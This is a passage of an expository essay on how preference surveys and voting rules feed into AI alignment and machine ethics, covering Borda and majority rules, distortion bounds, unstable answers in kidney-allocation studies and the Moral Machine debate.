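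Ge and colleagues also prove that these methods fail "pairwise majority consistency". This condition requires a rule to return the majority's ranking whenever the majority's answers on each pair form a consistent ranking that some set of weights can produce. A rule that uses only the majority's answer on each pair can meet this condition, but any linear rule of this kind must sometimes violate unanimity.

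Ge and colleagues construct a rule that meets both criteria. It is based on Copeland and considers only rankings that a set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Developers may also be able to keep Bradley-Terry. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that fitting the model to suitably reweighted comparisons can enforce both criteria.

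A designer who keeps the ordinary method can at least check its weights against any pairs on which all or nearly all respondents agreed. This check would reveal the problem in the clarity example.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure how far a voting rule can fall short of the best average welfare. They define a rule's distortion as the highest average welfare any option could provide, divided by the average welfare the rule achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A rule with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the available welfare.

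They assume that each option gives each person a welfare between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to their own Bradley-Terry models, in which an option's score is β times the welfare it gives them. The number β is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose the option that is better for them. If each person answers one question, then even with unlimited people no rule can guarantee a distortion below

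D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Borda, and therefore of pooled Bradley-Terry scores, is at most D². They also prove that it is always greater than D with three or more options, and at least about β when β is large. The table shows these bounds as the share of the best possible welfare that each rule guarantees.

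| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lottery | Borda, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because the frequency of people's mistakes reveals something about how much they care. If they almost never make mistakes, their answers show only which option they prefer.

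Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound using an example in which a minority cares intensely about one answer. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people get a welfare of 1 from that answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from that answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Choices then split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair, so no rule can identify the answer the minority prefers. Yet its average welfare is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

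These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. For the group it served worst, its average distortion was 1.28, which means it achieved 78% of the best welfare possible from any single choice or lottery. A method that could serve different groups different coffees reduced the distortion to 1.08, but a system can do this only if it has some information about its users.

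Developers also usually limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that, under this limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the bound D. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute this exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the original model tends to produce. Without a mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The two papers share an author, Haghtalab, and their results are compatible. Together they give designers a reason to collect comparisons of the answers their system is likely to give.

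### Giving minorities a share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that both Borda and maximal lotteries can give one side its preferred answer every time, even when opinion is almost evenly split. If 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% the other, both rules always choose the first, and a tiny shift in opinion would make them always choose the second.

They propose "population-proportional alignment", which requires that

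chance of choosing an option ≥ α × share of people who rank it first

where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. It can depend on the population, and a value of 1 means exact proportionality. Kim and colleagues also require a limit on what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that no group can guarantee its favourite unless it makes up the whole population.

Randomised dictatorship meets both requirements, but it requires people's first choices, and the win rates on each pair don't always determine them. Suppose half of one population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair is tied in both populations, but A is the first choice of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second.

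Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the win rates, and choose probabilities close to them. This is possible because anyone who ranks an answer first will choose it over every rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate. In the medicine example, the limits are 55% for the direct answer, 45% for the cautious one and 10% for the refusal. If the assistant chooses in proportion to these limits, it gives the three answers 50%, 41% and 9% of the time. Each group then gets at least 91% of its proportional share, whatever the true first choices are.

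Like randomised dictatorship, this kind of fairness depends only on first choices, so it can miss a good compromise. Kim and colleagues also offer a version that can be adjusted gradually from proportional shares towards always choosing the Condorcet winner, but the designer still has to decide how far to adjust it.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

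- The rule respects unanimity.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Borda fails the second condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the medicine example, adding nine copies of the refusal moved the original above the cautious answer, although no one changed how they ranked those two. Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

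Under the theorem, no voting rule works perfectly for every possible set of rankings, but a designer's survey may not contain a difficult set. The theorem doesn't imply, as people sometimes think, that every voting rule is arbitrary or that no AI system can reflect a group's preferences. Majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd, the options lie on a single scale, and, on each side of their favourite, every person prefers the closer options. The three drafts lie on a scale from direct to refusal, and the majority votes give a consistent ranking, with direct first, cautious second and refusal third.

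The theorem also does not apply when there are only two options. If a survey asks whether the assistant should remove a person's name from a summary, all else equal, its designers can follow the majority.

Arrow's theorem applies to voting rules that use only the order in which people rank options. A designer who could compare how much different people gain or lose might use a rule that the theorem doesn't cover. But forced choices don't provide this information, so collecting more of them doesn't get around the theorem.

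### The case for Borda and the case for majority rule

Supporters of Borda argue that a bare majority shouldn't be able to impose an option that everyone else ranks last. In the medicine example, 45 people rank the direct answer last, while nobody ranks the cautious answer last. Supporters also argue that the other options provide useful evidence, which majority voting ignores. Someone who ranks several options between the cautious answer and the direct one probably has a stronger preference between those two than someone who ranks them next to each other.

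Supporters of majority rule reply that 55 people out of 100 prefer the direct answer to the cautious one. The cautious answer wins under Borda only because the pool includes the refusal, which loses to both other answers. It is hard to explain to the 55 why including an answer that most people consider worst or second worst should change the result. Critics also argue that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

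Nehring suggests that rankings of other options may be informative if those options are genuinely different, but that obvious minor variants of an existing option add no information and shouldn't affect the result. Nehring proposes keeping Borda's method but weighting each rival by the share of people who rank it first, so a copy that everyone considers inferior gets zero weight. In the medicine example, the direct answer wins narrowly under this rule, by 0.52 to 0.51, with or without inferior copies. An odd defect of the rule is that an option can lose because some people move it up in their rankings.

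Halpern and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a decision about values that developers should make openly, since developers who use the usual training methods adopt a rule by default. They don't recommend one rule for every purpose. Majority rules have a clear advantage when the options come from a language model or from randomly combined attributes, because the number of similar options in the pool is then largely accidental. The argument for Borda is stronger when there are a few clearly different options and a compromise that most people can accept matters more than a narrow majority's first choice.

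A designer can run several voting rules on the same answers with little extra work. The choice of rule doesn't matter for that survey if they all produce the same winner. When the winners differ, as they do for the medicine question, the designer should publish the winner under each rule and explain the choice of rule.

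## Forced answers, undecided people and rules that no single pair reveals

A survey answer may not record what the respondent prefers, though averages and voting rules both treat it as if it does. The respondent may want an option that isn't on the screen, may answer differently next week, or may care about something that no single pair of options can show.

### The missing answer

Bigman and Gray objected that the Moral Machine had no button for treating everyone equally. How much this matters depends on how people who want equality choose without that button. Suppose 60% of visitors would choose "treat them equally" if the button existed, 30% would spare the younger group and 10% the older one. If three quarters of the 60% spare the young when they have to pick, the site records 30 + 45 = 75% for sparing the young, which is close to the published figure of 74.5%.

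A defender of the Moral Machine can answer that people who want equality are free to ignore age, for example by always keeping the car on course. Half of their choices would then favour the young by chance. They could make up at most 51% of visitors, because 49 + 51/2 = 74.5, and at least 49% of visitors would want to spare the young. Both accounts fit the data. Leaning towards a child when forced to pick is also different from supporting a rule that ranks people by age.

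People do use another option when they have one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people who chose between two patients needing the same kidney and could also flip a coin. People chose the coin at fairly similar rates across the scenarios, while the models, all since superseded, rarely did. A coin flip is also the only way to give both patients the same chance, so some people may have chosen it because they firmly believe in equality and others because they couldn't decide, and a single extra option can't distinguish between these reasons.

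### The same kidney question, many times over

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people change their answers. In the larger of two studies, 52 people chose between two kidney patients at a time in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, waiting time, working hours after the transplant, and obesity. Each session had 60 questions, and six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled.

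Boerstler and colleagues define a person's stability on a pair as the share of times that person gave their own most common answer, so it runs from 50% to 100%.

| Pair | People's choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99% or more | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First hard pair | 63% | 85.8% |
| Second hard pair | 53% | 86.4% |
| Third hard pair | 72% | 87.9% |

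On the hard pairs, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. In the smaller study, with 19 people and different features, the figure was 5% to 10%.

Carelessness doesn't explain this well. People had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the second hard pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer. The amount of information doesn't explain it either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, like the hard ones.

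A better explanation is that some choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weight vector to each person's answers and used it to score both patients in each pair. On the hard pairs, the smaller the gap between a person's two scores, the less stable that person's answers (correlation 0.43). This is a problem for estimating a person's weights, because close choices also provide the most information about those weights.

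The instability also affects the weights. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs. Models of an artificial respondent that followed a fixed rule without mistakes agreed on 89%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, and about six or seven percentage points come from people themselves.

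The gap between people's agreement with themselves and with strangers is probably larger than the measured five points. Models of two different people agreed on 78% of pairs, but each of these models used all of a person's sessions. They therefore had less fitting error than the single-session models used to measure people's agreement with themselves.

None of these figures distinguishes people who wavered from people who changed their minds. Suppose one person answers AAAAABBBBB over ten sessions and another answers ABBABAABAB. Both have a stability of 50%. The first person seems to have moved from A to B, so a designer should use the later answers. The second has no settled view, so using the latest answer would be arbitrary. To distinguish the two cases, a designer can check whether answers a day apart agree more often than answers a week apart. If they do, people's views are drifting,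 and weights estimated once will go out of date.

### What people say when they explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Each person discussed three pairs of patients, including two chosen from the earlier research because people had wavered over them.

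While giving their reasons, four of the 20 changed their view of whether a feature mattered. One first said that working hours after the transplant should not count, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. One chose a patient with a dependent over a patient who would live ten years longer, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

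Many participants felt that adding up weighted features was close to what they did, though they could only rank the features and could not put numbers on them. Their explanations were more complicated than a weighted sum:

- Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature unevenly. Some counted waiting time only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.
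- Some ignored a feature when the difference was small, such as two years on the waiting list.
- Some let one feature decide whether another mattered. Two people counted child dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young.
- Some gave less priority to patients for past conduct, such as drinking, as a matter of responsibility. Others used the same fact only to predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney.

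A linear model can misjudge, in a predictable way, a respondent who cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. If the survey shows three kinds of pair equally often, the best-fitting logit weight for this respondent is about 0.97 per dependent.

| Pair | How often the person picks the patient with more dependents | What the linear model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None against one | 90% | 73% |
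| None against two | 90% | 87% |
| One against two | 50% | 73% |

A system using this weight would always prefer a patient with two dependents to an otherwise identical patient with one, even though this respondent sees no reason to.

Linear models often predict choices well anyway, as they did in the heart transplant project. Boerstler and colleagues also found that the fit did not improve when they added the patients' raw feature values to the differences between patients. Interviews can be unreliable too, since people may make up a rule after choosing. But a model that is accurate overall can still make errors that fall on particular patients, such as those with exactly one dependent. Designers can look for these errors by comparing predictions with answers for each combination of levels.

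Keswani and colleagues also raise a concern about trust. They argue that people expect a system making moral decisions to reason in a way they recognise, but that a model can predict their choices without reasoning that way.

### Correcting for slips

The usual statistical approach treats a changed answer as a mistake. Clayton and colleagues assume that each respondent has a definite preference between any two profiles and sometimes reports the opposite by accident. If so, researchers can measure how often this happens by repeating a question.

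In the paper's eight replications, 3,289 people answered five tasks and then a sixth that repeated the first with the sides swapped. On average, 77% chose the same profile both times, and this share ranged from 73% to 81% across the studies. None of the 9,472 people in all the paper's surveys reported noticing a repeated task.

Let τ be the chance of a slip and R the share of people who answer the same way twice. Two answers match if both are right or both are slips, so

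R = (1 − τ)² + τ², which gives τ = (1 − √(2R − 1)) / 2.

The corrected estimates are

true share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ) and true AMCE = observed AMCE / (1 − 2τ).

With τ at 15%, an observed head-to-head share of 64% for privacy becomes 70% after correction. The correction requires only that slips be unrelated to which option people prefer.

Researchers can estimate R even when a survey has no repeated task. Clayton and colleagues plot how often a person's answers to two tasks agree against the number of attributes on which the tasks differ, then extend the line to zero differences. In all eight studies, the resulting estimate was close to the one from repeating a task. The method requires no extra tasks, but it assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data.

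Equal shrinkage doesn't change the ratios between attributes, so the correction matters most when a designer compares groups. Younger, non-white and male respondents often gave less consistent answers. Suppose 80% of each of two groups want an assistant to protect privacy, but R is 85% in one group and 70% in the other. The survey will show 75% support in the first group and 69% in the second. A designer might then wrongly give the second group a lower privacy weight.

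Clayton and colleagues compared groups on 1,870 AMCEs from the eight replications. Correction widened the gap between groups in 82% of cases, narrowed it in about 12% and reversed it in 5%. In one study, women and men appeared to differ by four percentage points over immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorisation. After correction, the difference was half a point and no longer statistically significant.

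### When the respondent is torn

The correction is wrong if people change their answers because they can't decide. The table compares two populations choosing between a private and a revealing answer. In the first, everyone has a firm view but picks the other answer by mistake 15% of the time. In the second, half the people have a firm view and always follow it, and the other half are undecided and choose at random.

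| | Everyone has a view, some slip | Half are torn |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly prefer the private answer | 70% | 39% |
| Firmly prefer the revealing answer | 30% | 11% |
| Cannot decide | 0% | 50% |
| Choose the private answer when forced | 64% | 64% |
| Give the same answer twice | 75% | 75% |
| Corrected share for the private answer | 70% | 70% |

Both populations produce the same data, so the correction returns 70% for both. In the second population, only 39% of people firmly support privacy, and the correction reaches 70% by also counting 31 of every 50 torn people as supporters. The uncorrected 64% at least divides the torn people evenly. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that errors may arise in other ways and need other corrections.

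Asking the same question more than twice helps. If everyone had the same 14% chance of departing from their usual answer, about one in five people would give the same answer ten times in a row, and one in twenty would give it 20 times in a row. On the first hard pair in the kidney study, more than a third of participants never changed their answer, while nine people gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time. A single slip rate can't produce that spread. Some people found the choice easy, and others seem to have had no settled view.

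In the kidney study, how consistently people answered depended heavily on the pair, but evidence from Clayton and colleagues appears to conflict with that. They tested 48 pairs of imaginary news articles in two samples and found no systematic differences in consistency between pairs. A pair with low consistency in one sample did not reliably have low consistency in the other (correlation 0.23, not statistically significant).

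One reason is that Boerstler and colleagues chose easy pairs on which nearly everybody would agree, and Clayton and colleagues also found differences when they built extreme cases. The averages and spreads in the kidney study imply that two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time on a hard pair and at least 98% of the time on an easy one. The figure for hard pairs is close to those for ordinary conjoint surveys. Another reason is that different people find different pairs hard. If one pair is a close call for some people and obvious to others, and the next pair is the reverse, both will have the same average consistency. Average consistency can therefore stay flat across pairs even though each person wavers mainly on their own close calls.

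A designer can test for this by giving a random half of respondents a "cannot decide" button. If few people use it and consistency stays at 75%, slips are the more likely explanation and the correction is reasonable. If many use it and the remaining answers become much more consistent, the survey was recording indecision as preferences.

### Priorities that concern the whole rule

Even a respondent who is certain and makes no mistakes may hold a view that single pairs can't reveal. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities, each with a weight. Each priority ranks whole decision rules, which specify what a system does in every case. Examples of priorities are "save the most people" and "don't let one group bear most of the harm".

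The person answers a question about one case by comparing two rules that differ only in that case. If the priority is to save the most people, the answer is the same whatever the system does in other cases. Flanigan and Si call such a priority separable. If the priority is about groups, the better choice depends on who has gained or lost in all the other cases.

Suppose the clinic has one appointment this week and one next week, and for each it must choose between a patient from the north of the town and one from the south. A respondent from the north cares mostly about equal shares (weight 0.9) and slightly about their own district (weight 0.1).

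| Appointments for the north | Equal shares | Own district | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The survey asks who should get this week's appointment. Equal shares favours the south by one full point if the north will get next week's appointment, and the north by one full point if the south will. The question doesn't mention next week, and for a respondent who gives both possibilities the same weight, they cancel out. Only the small preference for their own district remains, so they choose the north, and they do so again when asked about next week.

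An analyst will conclude that this person wants the north to get everything. The resulting rule scores 0.10 out of a possible 0.95, even though every answer was honest and the model fits the answers perfectly.

Flanigan and Si prove that asking more questions of this kind does not help. When a priority's reasons cancel exactly, as they do here, the answers are compatible with any weight on that priority from zero up to, but not including, one. This holds even if the analyst already knows that the person might have such a priority.

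If the reasons don't cancel exactly, the priority affects the answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose another respondent wants the north to get 55% of appointments because 55% of the town lives there, and measures a rule's fault by adding up each district's squared distance from its target. If the south gets the other appointment, choosing the north lowers the total by 0.60. If the north gets the other one, choosing the south lowers it by 0.40. Choosing the north is better on average, so this person also chooses the north both times. A separable model again gives the north every appointment, although the person wanted a nearly even split.

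These results depend on how respondents handle what the question leaves out. Flanigan and Si assume that people weigh the possible rules for all other cases without favouring any of them. Real respondents may picture something more specific, such as a system that already neglects the south, and would then answer differently. They may also balance their answers across the survey. Analysts try to rule out such carry-over between questions, but it may be the only sign that a respondent cares about fair shares.

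The simplest remedy is to ask about totals. The clinic could show respondents the monthly results of two rules, one that gives the north 55 of 100 appointments and one that gives it 80, and ask which is better. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words first, then using those descriptions to interpret their answers to pairs. They have not tested this with respondents. A phrase such as "fair shares" can translate into several formulas, and the person may not know which one they mean.

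### Letting people say they cannot decide

Flanigan and Si's model also explains indecision. For each question, it adds up the priorities that favour the first option and, separately, those that favour the second. The person is indifferent if both totals are small, and in conflict if both are substantial and nearly equal. The next table applies this to choices between a private and a detailed answer, with both thresholds at 0.25. The person is indifferent if the sum of the totals is below 0.25, and in conflict if the sum is at least 0.25 but the totals differ by less than a quarter of it.

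| Tally for private | Tally for detailed | State | Bradley-Terry chance of choosing private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | Prefers private | 98% |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | In conflict | 62% |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | Indifferent | 55% |

A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two options' tallies, so it treats a painful dilemma and a trivial choice almost alike. The distinction matters to the system's designers because the assistant can settle a trivial choice either way, but a dilemma may be a case to pass to a person.

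Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people, each with weights on five features of a patient, to estimate how forced answers affect the weights. The simulated people followed one of three habits when undecided and otherwise answered as a Bradley-Terry model predicts. The learned rule then chose among five patients at a time. Losses are shares of the gap between the best and worst available choices.

| What undecided people do when forced | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
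|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Forcing answers therefore did little harm to typical decisions, but considerable harm to the weights and to decisions in some unusual cases. This matters more to a designer who publishes the weights as public values, or whose system handles rare emergencies, than to one who needs good choices most of the time.

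Allowing "cannot decide" can also make a survey shorter. Suppose a person's weights on privacy and detail add up to one, and a question offers a full unit of privacy against a full unit of detail. A forced choice of privacy shows only that the weight on privacy is probably above 0.5, which rules out half of the range. With a threshold of 0.25, "cannot decide" places that weight between 0.375 and 0.625, which rules out three quarters of the range.

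In the simulations, with both thresholds at 0.4, a method that used undecided answers brought the total error in the weights, on a scale from 0 to 2, below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. Forced answers gave an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even when respondents resolved every dilemma exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A third method let respondents say they were undecided but discarded those answers, and its error was 0.34, worse than with forced answers.

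Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference hardly improved the estimates, so one button for both is enough for learning weights, though not for deciding which cases to pass to a person.

The size of these gains may not carry over to a real survey. The simulated people always knew when they were undecided and reported it accurately, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might use the button to avoid the effort of choosing. The computer also chose each question to be as informative as possible, while conjoint surveys usually draw questions at random, which may make undecided answers less useful. When the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything, ideal forced answers did better. All the priorities in the simulations were also separable, so the button does not help recover a preference for fair shares.

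There is some evidence that people are undecided about these choices. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of the kidney interviews for hedging, changes of direction and statements of difficulty. They found at least one such sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in eight interviews they found signs on two or more of the three pairs. But the interviewers had chosen two of those pairs because they were difficult, so indecision is probably less common in an ordinary survey.

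Teaching a system to recognize when people are undecided is harder than collecting their answers. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small language models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who could pick one of two kidney patients or flip a coin. The models began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The training examples described the patients but not the person choosing, so the models could not learn that different people may be undecided about different cases.

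## Whether a measured tradeoff should bind the system

Suppose a survey had none of these faults, and the clinic knew exactly how the people it serves would trade off age, benefit and waiting time. It would still have to decide whether its system should follow them. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Experts disagree about the right tradeoff.
2. The system has to act anyway.
3. The judgments of the people affected deserve weight.
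4. The survey captures those judgments.

A designer might conclude that the system should use the survey's weights. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar argument for their averaged model of Moral Machine voters. They point out that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing on which ones a machine should follow, and they propose combining people's opinions instead.

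### How far the premises hold

Experts disagree about some tradeoffs more than others. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop, to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. Their report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), bans choosing between crash victims by age or gender, but the members could not fully agree on when a car should minimise deaths. The first premise therefore supports a survey about the number of deaths better than one about victims' ages.

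Members of the public disagree too, and about a quarter of the choices in the Moral Machine's age dilemmas spared the older group. If disagreement among experts is a reason not to follow any of them, a designer needs some further reason to follow the majority of the public over the minority. The usual reason is that voting is fair, but experts also disagree about which procedures are fair. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that combining people's views does not avoid moral theory, because somebody must still decide who takes part, how to measure their views and how to combine them. It warns that this can hide the moral choices inside a procedure. That danger is real, but expert committees face it too, because they also need members and a way to settle disputes. It is therefore a better argument for being open about these choices than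 for rejecting surveys.

The second premise is harder to reject than it looks. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) argues that ordinary driving contains the same tradeoff as crash dilemmas, in small amounts, in reply to critics who often dismiss those dilemmas as freak events. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk from one person to another depending on how much room it leaves on each side. Over millions of miles, these small shifts add up to deaths. The paper describes two hypothetical programs for driverless cars, both of which would result in far fewer deaths than conventional cars cause.

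| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 |

Designers who pick a program also pick a tradeoff, even if they asked no one about it. But a system can act without scoring people. The clinic could draw lots or serve whoever asked first, and an assistant can often ask its user. These rules don't need survey weights, but they still favour some people over others, so designers have to justify them too.

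The third premise can mean, among other things, that people's judgments are evidence of what is right. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a suggestion by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's moral views can do better than any individual, because individual mistakes cancel out. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and surveying more people will lower that further.

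Another meaning is that people should have a say in rules they must live under. This is a strong reason to ask the people affected, but most Moral Machine users were in their twenties or thirties, while a rule that spares the young puts the old at risk. It also supports giving people some influence over the rule, which is less than letting their answers decide it.

In their 2018 article, Awad and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that even a solution ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused to use the cars. Regulators who care about safety should take this seriously, since the cars can't save lives if nobody buys them. But this argument shows only that a rule needs public acceptance, and people can come to accept a rule they would not have chosen.

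This section accepts the fourth premise as far as measurement goes. The Moral Machine asked, "What should the self-driving car do?", so the answers are arguably moral judgments, not just statements of taste. Awad and colleagues also have a good response to the objection that people would act differently in a real crash. They want to know what people think is best after reflection, because designers can program a car in advance and don't have to copy a frightened driver. Still, a judgment about one crash may differ from a judgment about a rule for every crash, as it does for people who would prefer a rule that treats everyone equally.

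### From what people prefer to what is right

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) argues that facts about people's values can't by themselves establish what a machine should do, because facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do. Even if few people are honest, it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical. Similarly, about 65% of the relevant Moral Machine choices spared executives over homeless people, but it doesn't follow that a car should do the same. Philosophers call this mistake deriving an "ought" from an "is", or the naturalistic fallacy.

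To get from a measured tradeoff to a rule for the system, a designer could add the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people. Kim and colleagues reject this premise, noting that most people cheat a little and that whole societies have condoned slavery. Developers can keep bad examples out of the data, but the machine's standards then come from the developers' own principles, which they should state and defend. The Moral Machine's designers, for example, left race out of their scenarios. Kim and colleagues regard this as an ethical choice, and argue that the results therefore neither describe a culture accurately nor rest on an ethical principle.

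Calling the fitted weights "utilities" does not strengthen the case for binding the system to them. In a model of choice, a utility is a number that reproduces people's choices, which may come from prejudice, whereas utilitarian philosophers use the word for something good in itself, such as happiness.

The objection succeeds against anyone who treats a survey result as proof of what is right. It does less damage to the four-premise argument, because the third premise already makes a claim about what ought to happen. A designer could also defend a narrower extra premise, that a public system should follow a fair vote of those it affects when several options are morally acceptable and people disagree about them. Slavery is not a counterexample, because it is not an acceptable option. But the designer would need a way other than the vote to determine which options are acceptable.

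Kim and colleagues still see a role for surveys. In their approach, an ethical principle sets the conditions an action must meet to be right, and observation helps show whether the action meets them. One of their examples is a car that pulls into moving traffic without waiting for a gap. Drivers in some places expect this and make room, while in others it could cause a crash. Asking people what driving they consider acceptable therefore helps predict the harm, but their approval doesn't make the action right. The clinic could similarly ask patients how much a longer wait would hurt them, and use the answers to apply a principle of reducing harm.

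Somebody has to choose the principles. Kim and colleagues use three: that a person's reasons for acting must still work if everyone acts on them, that an action should do as much good as the ethical alternatives, and that it should respect other people's autonomy. Philosophers dispute all of these, so a designer who adopts them still faces the disagreement that made a survey attractive.

### When an attribute should carry no weight

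The German commission's ninth rule, which covers unavoidable accidents, strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

These last two provisions seem to conflict. The Ethics Commission follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others because that would treat them as mere instruments. But when designers write a car's software, nobody knows who the victims will be. A program that minimises casualties could then be in everyone's interest, as vaccination can be even though it harms a few people. The commission accepts such a program only if it reduces the risk to every road user equally.

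This condition helps explain why numbers and age are different. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of three, and each of the four is equally likely to be the one standing alone. If the car chooses at random, everyone has a 50% chance of dying. If it always spares the larger group, everyone's chance falls to 25%. Now suppose it must hit either a younger person or an older one. One of them will die under any rule, and always sparing the younger person raises the older one's chance of dying from 50% to 100%.

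The same condition favours program A over program B without a survey. Compared with conventional cars, program A cuts passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%, while program B cuts passenger deaths by 99% and cyclist deaths by 5%.

The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. It thought that saving as many people as possible might be reasonable if several were already in immediate danger, but its members did not fully agree on this.

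A rule favouring the young might benefit each person over a whole life, because everyone is young before they are old. But people who are already old when the rule begins can only lose from it. The whole-life argument also does nothing to justify weights for gender, and little to justify them for social status.

Social status is the hardest case for anyone who wants to follow the survey. Awad and colleagues found a stronger preference for sparing higher-status characters in countries with more economic inequality (correlation 0.41 across 98 countries). They suggest that regular contact with inequality may shape moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may influence both the inequality and the preferences. If cars followed each country's answers, homeless people would tend to face the largest added risk in the most unequal countries.

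A defender can answer that the argument for using a survey never applied to status, because experts don't seriously disagree about it. This is a good answer, but it requires the designer to make a moral judgment before deciding which survey results to use. It would also be the same answer if 95% of choices had favoured executives.

German lawmakers took a similar view of personal features. The government's autonomous driving bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), requires accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority. If a car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, its system must not weight lives by personal features. The clause does not mention the number of people. The law took effect in July 2021, and Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas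 Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the commission's report helped lead to it. A commission member quoted in Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* argued that Germany's constitution rules out discriminatory legislation in any case.

### What the survey's authors want it used for

Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, mostly agree with these limits. In a footnote to the supplement of their 2018 article, they say that they do not endorse valuing some people above others, and do not suggest that cars should discriminate by any of the site's classifications. They write in the article that policymakers need not follow the public on age, gender, fitness or status. But they warn that policymakers who give children no special protection will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car kills children.

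Two years later, Awad and colleagues wrote that policy experts should decide ethical tradeoffs, rather than a referendum. They see the survey as a way to tell experts what citizens think, so that experts can either accommodate those views or prepare to justify a different rule. They add that the answers alone are not enough to guide how cars are programmed. In *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, an article for the magazine Behavioral Scientist, the team also warns that a reported preference may not make wise or just policy.

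These statements answer much of the is-ought objection, because the authors don't claim that their results show what is right. But the statements are not entirely consistent. The 2018 article ends by welcoming the chance to decide as a community what is right and to make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences", so readers had some excuse for mistaking the survey for a blueprint.

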